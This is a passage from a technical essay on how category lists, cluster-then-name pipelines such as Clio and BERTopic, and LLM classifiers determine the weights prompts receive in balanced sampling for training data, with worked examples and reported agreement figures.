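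### Lists that determine what gets generated

A category list has the most influence when the developer has no prompts yet. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guardrail trained on synthetic prompts. Its developers, at Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute of Technology and Sciences, completed their category list before generating any prompts. The list has 46 policies, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Of the policies, 29 cover harmful subjects such as fraud and self-harm, and 17 cover ordinary ones such as education, programming and daily life.

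For each harmful subcategory, the developers also recorded harmless requests that resemble it. Under arson, for example, they noted that fire investigators use words like "accelerant". A model can then write a harmful prompt and a harmless one with the same vocabulary, which should train the guardrail to respond to the user's intent rather than to keywords. The developers argue that this works only with narrow subcategories, because a subject as broad as violence has no obvious harmless counterpart. They also warn that a model given only a broad instruction tends to repeat a few typical cases.

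When a developer samples from an existing pool, a prompt on an unlisted subject falls into the residual category or the nearest named one. In a generated dataset, an unlisted subject may not appear at all. HaloGuard's list includes a catch-all policy for general harm, but someone still has to specify what goes into it.

The published totals suggest that the number of subcategories largely determined the mix of prompts. The harmful policies and their harmless counterparts have 82 percent of the subcategories and 83 percent of the 1,259,451 prompts. Both kinds of policy average a little over 400 prompts per subcategory, as would be expected if the developers aimed for similar numbers in each, although the totals don't show how much individual subcategories vary.

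The harmful policies average 83 subcategories, compared with 31 for the ordinary ones. If the developers had divided the ordinary policies as finely, those policies would have had 37 percent of the subcategories instead of 18. A guardrail may well need more examples near the boundary of harm than of daily life, but the developers could then state the intended share instead of letting it depend on how many subcategories they thought of.

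On average across seven tests, HaloGuard's smaller version outperformed open guardrails more than 30 times its size. This is good evidence for the method as a whole but weaker evidence for the category list, because the developers also introduced paired prompts, 46 languages and several other changes.

The authors of these lists disclose very different amounts, and users had little direct influence on most of the categories:

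| List | What the authors published | What part users played |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan's prompt labels | The procedure, the six dimensions and some examples of labels | Some of their requests were in the starting pool |
| Qwen3's domains | Four broad subject areas | None reported |
| SORRY-Bench | The full list, with reasons for its main divisions | None reported in writing the list |
| Community Alignment | The dataset and the collection procedure | Annotators wrote many prompts, and an outside advisory group reviewed the plans |
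| PLURAL | The dataset and the rule for selecting questions | Survey respondents answered the questions but did not choose them |
| HaloGuard | The 29 harmful policies and a worked example | None reported |

### A precedent from libraries

Librarians have dealt with a similar problem for more than a century. The Dewey Decimal Classification, which Melvil Dewey published in 1876, gives religion the numbers from 200 to 299, in ten divisions of ten numbers each. Seven of the ten divisions, from 220 to 289, cover the Bible and Christianity. Two cover religion in general and the philosophy of religion. All other religions share the last division, where Islam and Judaism have one number each, and Hinduism and Buddhism share a number with other religions of Indian origin. (Part of the Bible division covers the Hebrew Bible, so not all of the 70 percent is exclusively Christian.)

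Dewey's scheme probably suited the American college library where he worked, but it became a problem when libraries with very different collections adopted it. In the 1996 edition, editors moved general works on Christianity out of the number for religion as a whole and expanded the sections on Judaism and Islam. In the 2003 edition, they moved general topics in religion out of the division for other religions. They left the seven divisions in place because moving them would have forced libraries to relabel a great many books. The editors have also published an optional arrangement that orders religions by region and period.

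The editors of the Universal Decimal Classification, which grew out of Dewey's system, went further and rebuilt the religion class in 2000 so that Christianity is one of nine main divisions.

In a library, a cramped division mostly means longer numbers on the spines. It doesn't limit how many books about Islam the library buys. But balanced sampling turns the divisions into quotas. A developer who balanced religion prompts across Dewey's ten divisions would give 70 percent to the Bible and Christianity and 10 percent to all other religions combined. With the nine divisions from 2000, Christianity would get 11 percent. Professional classifiers who knew the subject well wrote both schemes.

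Developers can change a category list more easily than librarians can, because they have no books to relabel. But after a change they can no longer compare results across versions, which gives them some reason to keep a list they know is flawed.

### Should experts write the list?

Expert lists are most useful for rare and serious harms. Few users ask about chemical weapons, so a list based on ordinary requests would probably leave that topic out, and a developer wouldn't notice the gap until something went wrong. A stable list also lets a developer compare this year's model with last year's, and lets outsiders compare models from different companies.

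Some of the experts' categories reflect judgments that most developers already share. Xie and colleagues tested 56 models, which on average complied with only 9 to 11 percent of requests involving harassment, sexual crimes or crimes against children.

Other categories are much more open to dispute, and critics can fairly object that a list turns one institution's view into a standard. SORRY-Bench's example of legal advice is a request to draft a lease for a house in New Jersey. Its example of religious promotion is a request for a tweet saying that everyone should believe in God. Most models gave legal advice, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every such request. Many users would consider help with a lease useful rather than unsafe. A developer who balanced refusal training examples across all 44 categories would include as many for religious promotion as for terrorism.

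In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) add that the right answer depends on the setting. They criticize SORRY-Bench and other tests for applying the same criteria in every setting. For example, a question about masturbation is acceptable in a health forum that permits sexual topics but may break another site's rules. Xie and colleagues themselves recognize a version of this problem, noting that hate speech can be a crime in Germany while the US constitution often protects it.

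They answer that a detailed list is easier to customize. A company that wants its model to give legal advice can skip that category and keep the rest, which would be impossible if legal advice were part of a broad category of risky requests. This is a good answer for a test up to a point, but users can't easily add a subject that the authors missed, and the headline scores still use the whole list. Customization helps less with training data, because the developer chooses the categories and the people who later use the model have to accept the result.

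Another answer is to combine many institutions' lists, as Xie and colleagues did with their ten datasets. This reduces the influence of any one author, and in their case it also revealed gaps. But the lists may all omit the same concerns if the people who wrote them read the same company policy. Merging also creates a problem for balancing, since a concern that appears in one list gets the same share as one that appears in all ten.

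Dong and colleagues propose separating what a text does from whether a given platform allows it. Their list has five types of action, such as insult and hate, and ten types of target, such as nationality and profession. Each platform then forbids its own combinations. Someone still has to choose the actions and targets, but the categories no longer include the platform's rules. Dong and colleagues also tested more than 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that the models often failed to change their judgments when the rules changed.

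Developers can also give users more influence by letting them write the prompts, or by consulting the public about their models' principles, as some companies have done. This brings in subjects that specialists overlook, but which subjects come up depends on who takes part. Agarwal and colleagues note that more than 40 percent of PRISM's participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom, although the dataset spans 75 countries. Participants who write about whatever matters to them will also seldom cover the rare harms that expert lists cover best.

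## How do pipelines that cluster first and name afterwards arrive at their categories?

A developer who doesn't want to write a category list can try to find one in the prompts. An algorithm groups similar prompts into clusters, and a language model then names each cluster. This approach can find subjects no expert thought to list, but people still make choices at every step, and some of those choices determine how many categories a subject gets.

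*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes one such pipeline. Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. Clio isn't a tool for sampling training data, but the paper gives most of its prompts and settings, so a developer who wanted categories for balanced sampling could follow the same steps. Running the pipeline on 100,000 conversations would cost an estimated $48.81.

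### Summarizing each conversation

Clio starts from a random sample, which Anthropic draws in one of two ways. Sampling whole conversations gives long and short ones an equal chance of selection. Sampling Claude's replies, and then keeping one reply per conversation, favors long conversations. A subject that people settle with a single question therefore makes up a smaller share of the sample under the second method.

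A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, then answers a fixed question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Anthropic calls each question a facet. The grouping step uses only these answers, so anything they leave out can't affect the groups.

Whoever writes the question that the model answers about each request decides which requests count as similar. For example, a user might ask what to say at dinner about a sister who left the church. If the question is about the task, the model might answer that the user wants help preparing for a difficult conversation, which puts the request near ones about awkward talks with a boss. If the question is about the topic, the model might mention a family conflict over religion.

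The instructions also limit open-ended answers to two sentences in English and forbid proper nouns, to protect privacy. Read literally, this bans "Ramadan" and "Lent", so questions about either could be summarized as questions about religious fasting. The model doesn't always follow this rule, since the published sample summaries mention Minecraft and England. Whether two religious traditions end up in separate clusters may therefore depend on which names the model happened to keep.

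Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand and judged 96 percent of them accurate. The main errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary sometimes left out some of the user's requests, though it typically kept any harmful ones.

### Grouping the summaries

An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, and the k-means algorithm sorts the summaries into k clusters. It places k centers among the embeddings, assigns each summary to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its summaries, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The developer chooses k and the embedding model, which determines what counts as similar (usually subject more than format).

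Anthropic doesn't disclose its values of k, because they could help someone work out how much coordinated abuse Clio would miss. Jung and colleagues, who applied a similar pipeline to prompts from LMArena, tried values from 100 to 600. Larger values gave more specific clusters but left fewer prompts in each, which made it harder to tell the models' scores apart, so they chose 400 as a compromise. This is a sensible way to choose k for comparing models, but it doesn't help decide how much weight a subject should get in training.

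The data have no natural number of clusters. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as a continuum rather than a set of well-separated groups. The algorithm divides the continuum anyway and assigns every conversation summary to a cluster, however badly it fits.

Common subjects also get more clusters. The algorithm tries to minimize the total squared distance between summaries and their centers, so it gains most by placing centers where summaries are plentiful. There is a standard mathematical result for this when k is very large. If all subjects are equally varied, the number of clusters for a subject with n prompts is roughly proportional to

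n^(d/(d+2))

where d is the number of dimensions in which the summaries really vary, which is usually far below 768. A developer who draws equally from every cluster is therefore using a sampling exponent of about d/(d+2). If d is 10, the exponent is 0.83. In the invented pool of 10,000 prompts, religion would then get about 4.4 percent of the draws, compared with 3 percent under proportional sampling and 20 percent when religion is one of five named categories.

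Real pools won't follow the formula exactly, and a varied subject gets more clusters than a uniform one of the same size. But balancing across a very large number of k-means clusters can be much closer to proportional sampling than it sounds. It should do more to thin out near-copies, which sit so close together that they tend to share a cluster. Thinning out near-copies may be much of what Yasunaga's team gained from its million clusters.

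### Naming the clusters

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each cluster. It is given 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that lie closest to its center. The outside summaries help the model find a name that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbors. The name can have at most ten words and should reflect most of the cluster's summaries.

Under these rules, a cluster's name can easily miss a small topic within it. Suppose a cluster on religious practice has 1,000 summaries, 30 of them about Sikhism. There is about a one in five chance that the 50 summaries the model reads include none of those 30. Even if they include one or two, the model is instructed to name the cluster after the majority. The Sikhism prompts are still in the pool, but a reader couldn't tell that from the list of names.

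In another manual check, Tamkin and colleagues reviewed 5,904 assignments and found that about 3 percent of conversations didn't clearly belong in their cluster. For ordinary conversations, 99 percent of the clusters had accurate titles. This is good evidence that the names fit the clusters, but a different division of the same conversations might have produced names that fit just as well.

### Dropping small clusters and building a hierarchy

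To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts, and a model removes any whose description contains private information. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that the company merges some clusters that are too small to release, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities. Outside testers linked one cluster to a particular open-source project, and Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

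In balanced sampling, dropping a cluster would give all its prompts a weight of zero, and merging several would make them split one share. Both mostly affect rare subjects, which balancing is supposed to help. A developer with permission to train on the prompts has less need for such thresholds, and Anthropic doesn't apply them when it uses Clio to look for misuse.

Clio can produce thousands of clusters, so it arranges them in a hierarchy:

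1. It embeds the clusters' names and descriptions and divides them into neighborhoods of about 40 clusters.
2. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighborhood and merges the duplicates.
3. Claude assigns every cluster to the broader category that fits best, even if several would do.
4. Claude renames each broader category to match what it now contains.

Clio repeats this until it reaches the number of top-level categories the user chose. The user also chooses the number of levels, L, which includes the base clusters. Each level has about (n_top/n_base)^(1/(L−1)) times as many categories as the one below, where n_top is the number of top-level categories and n_base is the number of base clusters. With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top-level categories and three levels, this ratio is one tenth, so the middle level has about 100 categories.

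A broad top-level category can group very different requests. In one published example, a user asks which everyday concepts are real in one philosophical sense but not another. In a second, a user wants to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. Clio separates the two at the lower levels but puts both under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". If a developer balanced the sample across top-level categories, philosophy and machine learning would have to share one category's allocation.

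Jung and colleagues found that a fully automated hierarchy produced categories at inconsistent levels of abstraction. They added 10 percent of the higher-level categories by hand and moved 13 percent of the clusters. The final list came partly from the prompts and partly from their judgment of what belongs together.

### The BERTopic route

BERTopic, a freely available program, also starts with embeddings. It usually compresses them to a few dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbors close together, and then looks for dense regions with HDBSCAN. The developer sets a minimum cluster size instead of the number of clusters. Texts in sparse regions join no cluster and go into a residual category numbered −1.

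In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied this method to prompts from the website later renamed LMArena. They compressed the embeddings from 1,536 dimensions to five and required at least 32 prompts per cluster, so a subject with fewer couldn't have its own cluster, however distinctive it was. GPT-4-Turbo then named each cluster from ten sample prompts. This produced 600 clusters, the largest with only about 1 percent of the prompts. The team used the clusters to show that the prompts were diverse and to pick test questions, not to balance training data.

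The pipeline in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) adds a filter. A model scores each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and domain expertise. The pipeline drops clusters with low average scores and samples evenly from the rest. This removes clusters of greetings, but if applied to training data it might also remove short, vague messages from people in distress.

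Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) balanced NVIDIA's alignment dataset HelpSteer2 by topic. They took more than 95 percent of the prompts from ShareGPT, where ChatGPT users shared conversations. They removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code, because their American annotators weren't expected to know other languages and lacked coding expertise. They then used BERTopic to sort the remaining prompts into about 1,000 topics and "sampled uniformly from each topic", which most likely means they took equal numbers from each. The finished dataset has 10,681 prompts, or about 11 per topic.

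The team then sampled again by complexity, which a model had rated on five levels. The highest level got twice the weight of each of the others, so it should supply a third of the prompts. This can undo part of the topic balance, since a topic with mostly simple questions loses prompts to one with mostly complex requests. The earlier removal of code probably mattered more, because it left programming with almost no share, no matter how evenly the team sampled the rest.

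BERTopic's residual category can be very large. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) applied a similar pipeline to 20,040 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It found 118 topics, but 64.6 percent of the posts belonged to none of them. If a developer sampled equally from the 118 topics and the residual category, a post in an average-sized topic would be about 215 times as likely to be drawn as a residual post. Discarding the residual category would exclude nearly two thirds of the pool. User prompts may cluster better than these posts, but a developer should check the size of the residual category before balancing.

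Researchers commonly adjust the clustering settings until the topics look useful. *Analyzing GitHub Issues and Pull Requests in nf-core Pipelines* (2026) reports trying minimum cluster sizes from 30 to 200 before settling on 13 topics. In *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), one topic dominated the first run and obscured the finer discussions, so the researchers changed the settings and tried again.

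*How People Use ChatGPT* chose its cutoffs by eye, aiming for about 50 topics per country, and got between 36 and 53. To compare the countries, it grouped the topics into ten themes, including religion, by matching keywords in the topic names. It calls this step "lossy" because some names matched several themes. These choices are reasonable for exploring a dataset. In balanced sampling, however, each adjustment would also change the weights, so a developer who stops adjusting when the topics look right has partly set the weights to fit their own expectations.

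### What happens when the pipeline runs twice

Anthropic warns that two runs of Clio on the same data will produce different clusterings. The warning appears in guidance it published in August 2026, which it had written for research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations.

Claude may word its summaries of similar requests differently, which can split one topic across several clusters, while several small topics may end up in a single cluster. Differences in cluster size may therefore come partly from randomness in the model's output. Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using the clusters to understand what each category contains.

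The guidance is about usage research, but the problem is worse for balanced sampling. If one run puts religion in a single cluster and the next splits it into three, a usage researcher can add up the three and recover the total. But a developer who draws equally from 50 clusters gives religion 2 percent of the training set after the first run and 6 percent after the second, even though nobody decided that religion should matter more.

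Clio also assigns each conversation to a single cluster, although Anthropic estimates that roughly 10 percent of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. Someone might ask for help with a spreadsheet and then for advice on speaking at their mother's funeral. If Clio puts the conversation in a spreadsheet cluster, the funeral request doesn't affect the list of categories. Splitting conversations into separate prompts would help, but a single prompt can also cover two subjects, as the one about the sister does.

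Anthropic also warns about questions that force an answer, such as asking Claude to infer every user's attitude toward running. Claude might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. The company withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading clusters. It recommends letting the model answer that there is nothing notable. Without that option, a developer who asked which moral value each prompt involves would get a moral category even for a request to convert a file.

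Finally, the category names tend to emphasize harm. In the prompts for building the hierarchy, clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are "slightly preferred", which helps Anthropic find abuse. Anthropic warns that Claude's tendency to point out problems can strengthen this effect. For example, Claude may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy".

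These names can affect the larger clusters as well as the reader's impression, because Clio builds those clusters from the names and descriptions of smaller ones. A cluster of ordinary legal questions with an alarming name might be grouped with fraud. A developer who balanced data across the larger clusters would then count legal questions toward the share meant for harmful requests, and might also train the model to treat them as more likely to be harmful.

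### What the 94 percent accuracy figure measures

Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio reconstructed the categories of a synthetic dataset with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. To build the dataset, they wrote 20 broad categories by hand, such as financial planning or theological and philosophical questions. Claude then wrote subcategories, prompts and 19,476 conversations, spread evenly over 15 languages.

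Clio summarized and clustered these conversations without seeing the 20 categories. The researchers then gave it the list and had it assign each cluster to one category. This put 94 percent of the conversations in the right category, which shows that the summaries and small clusters kept enough information to sort conversations into a known list. Accuracy stayed above 92 percent in every language. On a second dataset, with 18 categories of concerning requests, accuracy was 84 percent. The researchers attribute the lower figure to Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, lower-quality test conversations, and overlap between the categories.

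The test doesn't measure whether Clio would arrive at the 20 categories by itself. The researchers also ran Clio without the list, but they judged those results only qualitatively. Most of the categories looked sensible, though Clio put a significant fraction of the questions about geopolitics into a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

The synthetic conversations were also easier to sort than real ones in some ways. Claude wrote each from a single subcategory, so few probably wandered between subjects. The categories averaged 974 conversations each, so the test is weak evidence about subjects with only a few dozen. Claude models both wrote and summarized the conversations, so the summaries may have been more accurate than summaries of real users' slang and half-explained requests would be. The published accuracy also covers only facets about a conversation's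 topic, and Anthropic warns against citing it for facets about users' emotions or the model's behavior.

### Do different models find the same categories?

The categories may not come from the data itself. If they did, different models should find much the same ones, and *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers about their relationships, the topic-modelling tool BERTopic found only two coarse clusters, even when van Nuenen varied the settings. People write about infidelity and about a controlling partner in much the same vocabulary, and the posts differ in the story they tell.

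He therefore had six language models read posts one at a time and, for each post, either reuse an existing category or propose a new one. The six produced 930 labels, which another model merged into 70 categories. Four of the six then sorted 11,565 posts into those categories, and all four chose the same primary topic for only 17.8 percent of the posts.

Much of the disagreement was about whether to describe a situation as harmful. In one post, a 19-year-old woman with severe anxiety about large groups wrote that her boyfriend insisted on spending every weekend with his family. One model classified the post under boundary violations. The others classified it under unequal effort in the relationship, family disapproval of a partner, or family conflict.

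The 17.8 percent figure makes agreement look lower than it is, because all four models had to agree. If each model independently picked a post's most popular category 65 percent of the time, all four would pick it about 18 percent of the time. The models were also inexpensive, and stronger ones might agree more often. But neither clustering nor direct reading gave a stable division of the counseling posts, and counseling is one of the subjects developers most want to cover well.

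A software engineering study, *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) took eight category lists that researchers had written for material such as bug reports and faulty code. They had five models generate new lists from the same material by two methods. In TnT-LLM, a model reads summaries in batches and revises a list as it goes. CLIMB clusters the items by embedding and then names the clusters, much as Clio does.

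The main measure of stability was the share of the human list's categories that had an approximate match in the generated list. The five models' averages ranged from 0.87 to 0.90 with TnT-LLM and from 0.77 to 0.85 with CLIMB, so changing the model made little difference to this share. When the researchers ran the same model five times, the share varied by at most 0.16 for TnT-LLM and 0.11 for CLIMB. To save money, they repeated runs only on their cheapest dataset, which has 81 items and six human categories.

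This stability came partly from Nakashima and colleagues telling each method how many levels and categories to produce, to match the human list. Someone clustering a new pool has no such list. Even with these instructions, TnT-LLM averaged 307 categories on one dataset where the human list had 92. Similar scores also don't guarantee similar lists, since two lists that each recover 85 percent of the human categories could share as few as 70 percent of them.

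The subject matter also differs, because calling a boyfriend's demand a boundary violation involves a moral judgment and identifying a connection timeout does not. A milder form of this difficulty appeared in the software study. CLIMB did well when a report's wording revealed its category, but worse when someone had to infer the cause of a failure. In one example, it created both "Network Dependency Failures" and "Remote Dependency Connection Flakiness", and the models that applied its categories split the same kind of timeout between them.

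The results differ mainly because the studies measured different things. Van Nuenen measured whether models put the same post in the same category. Nakashima and colleagues' stability figures describe the names on the list, and when they had models sort individual items, agreement was only moderate. Models can agree that a list should include religion and counseling but disagree about where the prompt about the sister belongs.

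Balanced sampling depends on both the categories and which prompts go in each. Suppose two models produce the same five categories for the invented pool, but the first puts 300 prompts under religion and the second puts those 300 there plus another 150, many of them about family conflict. Religion gets 200 of the 1,000 draws either way. With the second model, however, each of the original 300 prompts has a four in nine chance of selection instead of two in three, and about a third of the religion examples are prompts that the first model put in other categories.

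## How does a language model decide which category a request belongs to?

Pools of prompts are usually too large for people to sort by hand, so developers use an LLM classifier, a language model that takes each prompt along with the list of categories and outputs a category. The classifier's mistakes matter more in balanced sampling than in most other uses, because a prompt put in the wrong category also gets the wrong weight.

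### Instructions and the forced choice

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, published the instructions they gave their classifier. They had collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude and three other chatbots had shared publicly, and they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, label every user message. The instructions contain:

- 22 named categories with one-line definitions, such as translation or cooking and recipes
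- several sample messages for each category, some of them in French or Spanish
- two residual categories, "other" for a clear request that fits nothing else and "unclear" for a message whose purpose is hard to tell
- an order to reply with exactly one category
- a rule for conversations that involve several, which tells the model to pick the one most relevant to the last message

The sample messages probably influence the labels as much as the definitions do. The samples include "Is turkey bacon halal?" under cooking and "Summarize the Book of Matthew" under summaries. Both labels are correct, since this list sorts messages mostly by the kind of help the user wants. But a model given these examples will presumably label other questions about religious dietary rules as cooking too.

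A model may also go by a category's name and ignore its definition. If a developer defines religion to include secular ethics, for example, a model that relies on the name will probably leave secular ethics out. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) suggests checking for this by replacing the names with codes such as L001 and seeing whether the results change.

Even a model that follows the definitions closely lacks much of what trained coders know. Tai and Li describe a set of categories for statements about European summits. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the original coders reached 0.78 after several rounds of training. Independent coders who, like a language model, had only the published definitions reached about 0.43.

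The developer also chooses how much of the conversation the model sees. In a study of ChatGPT messages, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified each message separately but let the model read the ten before it. One of them explains on the blog Fork Lightning that they did this because many people use a single never-ending conversation that jumps between topics, but a message on its own often lacks context.

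### How a tie-breaking rule sets a request's weight

Suppose a user writes that her faith tells her to forgive her father, who beat her as a child, and asks how she can do it. The request is about both religion and counseling, so under balanced sampling its chance of selection from the invented pool depends on the rule for such cases:

| Rule | Category | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the subject | Religion | 67% |
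| Go by the kind of help wanted | Counseling | 40% |
| Go by the last message, in which she asks for a letter to her father | Writing | 8% |

All three rules are reasonable, but the first makes her request about eight times as likely to enter the training set as the third.

The rule also changes which requests remain in a category. If every request for personal help goes to counseling, the religion category loses requests from people who ask about their faith because they are in trouble, and is left with questions about doctrine, history and holidays. A developer could then draw 200 religion prompts and still train the model on very little of what believers struggle with.

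### Agreement with people

Researchers usually test a classifier by comparing its labels with people's. Raw agreement is misleading when one category is very common, because two careless labelers who both choose it most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two labelers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labeler uses each category.

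Another common measure, F1, is calculated for one category at a time. For religion, for example, precision is the share of prompts labeled religion that are about religion, and recall is the share of prompts about religion that get the label. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. This makes it more relevant to balanced sampling than overall accuracy.

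To test the ShareChat classifier, two authors independently labeled 100 English messages, with a kappa of 0.70, and then settled their disagreements. The classifier matched the agreed labels 82.0 percent of the time, with a macro-F1 of 76.9 percent. The sample was small, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 88 percent, and the macro-F1 is an average over 24 categories with about four messages each.

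In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) adapted the ShareChat list into 25 topics in seven groups for messages that ask for advice. One author and one paid annotator each labeled 100 prompts with a single dominant category, without seeing the model's labels. They chose the same group for 76 percent of the prompts, which gives a kappa of 0.72 after correcting for the roughly 16 percent agreement expected by chance. The model agreed with each of them on 67 percent, for a kappa of 0.61. When labels were compared by topic instead of group, kappa was 0.70 between the two people, and 0.55 and 0.57 between the model and each of them.

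The model therefore did noticeably worse than a second person would have, especially on the longer list. This is consistent with the 82 percent for ShareChat, because Yan's team compared the model with labels that two people had already discussed, while Baek's team compared it with each person's first choice.

Results for other kinds of text vary widely. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) had GPT-4o sort parliamentary speeches by policy topic, and *PERCEPT* (2026) had Gemini sort texts that mix Persian and English. In both, the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) matched topics found in web pages to 14 aspects of culture, a task on which even the two human annotators rarely agreed.

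| Study | What was labeled | Categories | Agreement between people | Model compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 100 English chatbot messages | 24 | 0.70 | 82.0% accuracy, 76.9% macro-F1 |
| Baek and colleagues | 100 English requests for advice | 7 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Baek and colleagues | The same requests | 25 | 0.70 | 0.55 and 0.57 |
| *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* | About 400 Croatian speeches | About 20 | 0.59 to 0.68 | 0.60 to 0.64 |
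| *PERCEPT* | Persian-English texts | 7 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| *FineWeb-CLaR* | 100 pairs of topic and category | 14 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

(The figures for speeches use Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa.)

People don't always agree on how to classify chatbot messages either. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji) checked its classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations, and the human annotators agreed on topic with a kappa of only 0.46.

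Much of the disagreement comes from prompts without a single right answer. When one of Baek's annotators was confident about a prompt, the model chose the same category as the annotator 89 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent when the annotator was unsure. A stronger model would probably fix some errors on clear prompts, but it can't find a single correct category for a prompt that belongs in two.

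Accuracy also differed by category. For relational and emotional requests, the model's F1 was 0.96 against one annotator and 1.00 against the other, while for the residual group it was 0.41 and 0.35. The high scores are encouraging for counseling, although the study left out health care and covered only requests for advice.

### Small models that copy the labels

Running a large model over millions of prompts is slow and expensive, so a developer may have it label a sample and then train a small model to predict the same labels. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) describe doing this for seven categories of harmful requests. They used a model with 8 billion parameters to label about 97,000 prompts in roughly eight hours, then trained several smaller models on the labels, including one with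 66 million parameters.

The small models also learn the large one's mistakes. The large model often missed personal information, even in a synthetic dataset that contained nothing else. It also marked some prompts from two collections of exclusively harmful prompts as safe. The team added the missing label to 1,711 prompts, corrected about 150 of the others and dropped 90. They could find these errors because they knew where the prompts came from, but logs of ordinary use lack this information.

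Copying can also make a model much worse at recognizing a rare category. Safe prompts made up 68 percent of the data, and only about 1,300 prompts concerned self-harm. When the team trained one of the small models without giving rare categories extra weight, its F1 for self-harm fell from 0.57 to 0.20 because it labeled too many prompts as safe. Developers who want to balance a pool may first have to balance the classifier's training data.

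### Languages and dialects

Yan's team tested its classifier only in English, but 38 percent of the ShareChat conversations are in other languages. Tests elsewhere suggest that accuracy is lower for ways of writing that are rare in training data.

The clearest evidence is about small models. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (Blaschke, Winkler and Plank, 2025) trained classifiers on standard German and tested them on the same sentences in dialect. The classifiers identified topics 7.9 to 12.0 percentage points less accurately in Swiss German than in standard German. They identified what users wanted from a virtual assistant 6.1 to 36.7 points less accurately in Bavarian. Both ranges cover written and spoken input.

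Large models may handle nonstandard spelling better. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) tested several of them on sorting sentences by topic in Piedmontese, a regional language of Italy with no single accepted spelling. Their scores were generally lower than, but comparable to, those for the other languages, and smaller models did worse, though the test used only 75 sentences. The evidence for English dialects is indirect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that models gave more wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in Singaporean or African American English, but it didn't test topic labels.

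If a classifier recognizes fewer of the religion prompts written in one dialect, speakers of that dialect lose part of the extra weight that balancing was meant to give them. The developer would not see this loss in the category totals.

### What errors do to the weights

Suppose a classifier finds 80 percent of the religion prompts in the invented pool and wrongly labels 1 percent of all other prompts as religion. The religion bin then holds 240 of the 300 religion prompts and 97 of the 9,700 others. Although the classifier is right about whether a prompt concerns religion 98.4 percent of the time, 29 percent of the bin is not about religion. These error rates are plausible because they give an F1 of 0.75 for religion, close to the ShareChat classifier's average.

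A balanced draw takes 200 of the 337 prompts in the religion bin, so each has a 59 percent chance of selection. About 142 of the 200 are on religion and 58 are on something else. The 60 missed religion prompts end up in other bins. Each would have only a 3.3 percent chance of selection in the coding bin, about one-eighteenth of the chance in the religion bin, and about a 36 percent chance in the counseling bin. Religion's real share of the training set is therefore about 14 percent if all the missed prompts land in coding and 16 percent if they all land in counseling, although the developer's records list it as 20 percent.

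Mistakes in the other direction give some prompts far too much weight. A request to fix a bug in a church's website becomes about 18 times as likely to be drawn if the classifier labels it as religion. Under proportional sampling, neither kind of mistake would matter, because a prompt's chance of selection doesn't depend on its label.

The same error rates do more damage in smaller categories. If a category has n of the N prompts in the pool, and the classifier has recall r and false-positive rate f, then

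share of the bin that doesn't belong = f(N − n) / (r·n + f(N − n))

With the same error rates, a separate bin for the six prompts about Sikhism would hold about five of them and 100 unrelated prompts, which would make up 95 percent of the bin. A narrower category should attract fewer false positives, but the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 5,000 to reduce that share to 29 percent. Splitting a category to represent small groups better can therefore fill their bins with unrelated requests.

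Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Nemotron-CC-Math*. They were collecting mathematics from a large archive of web pages, where it makes up less than 1 percent of the content. When they tried to make simple classifiers find more of it, they got "drastic drops in precision", so they stopped refining the classifiers and used lists of pages that earlier projects had filtered.

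### The residual category

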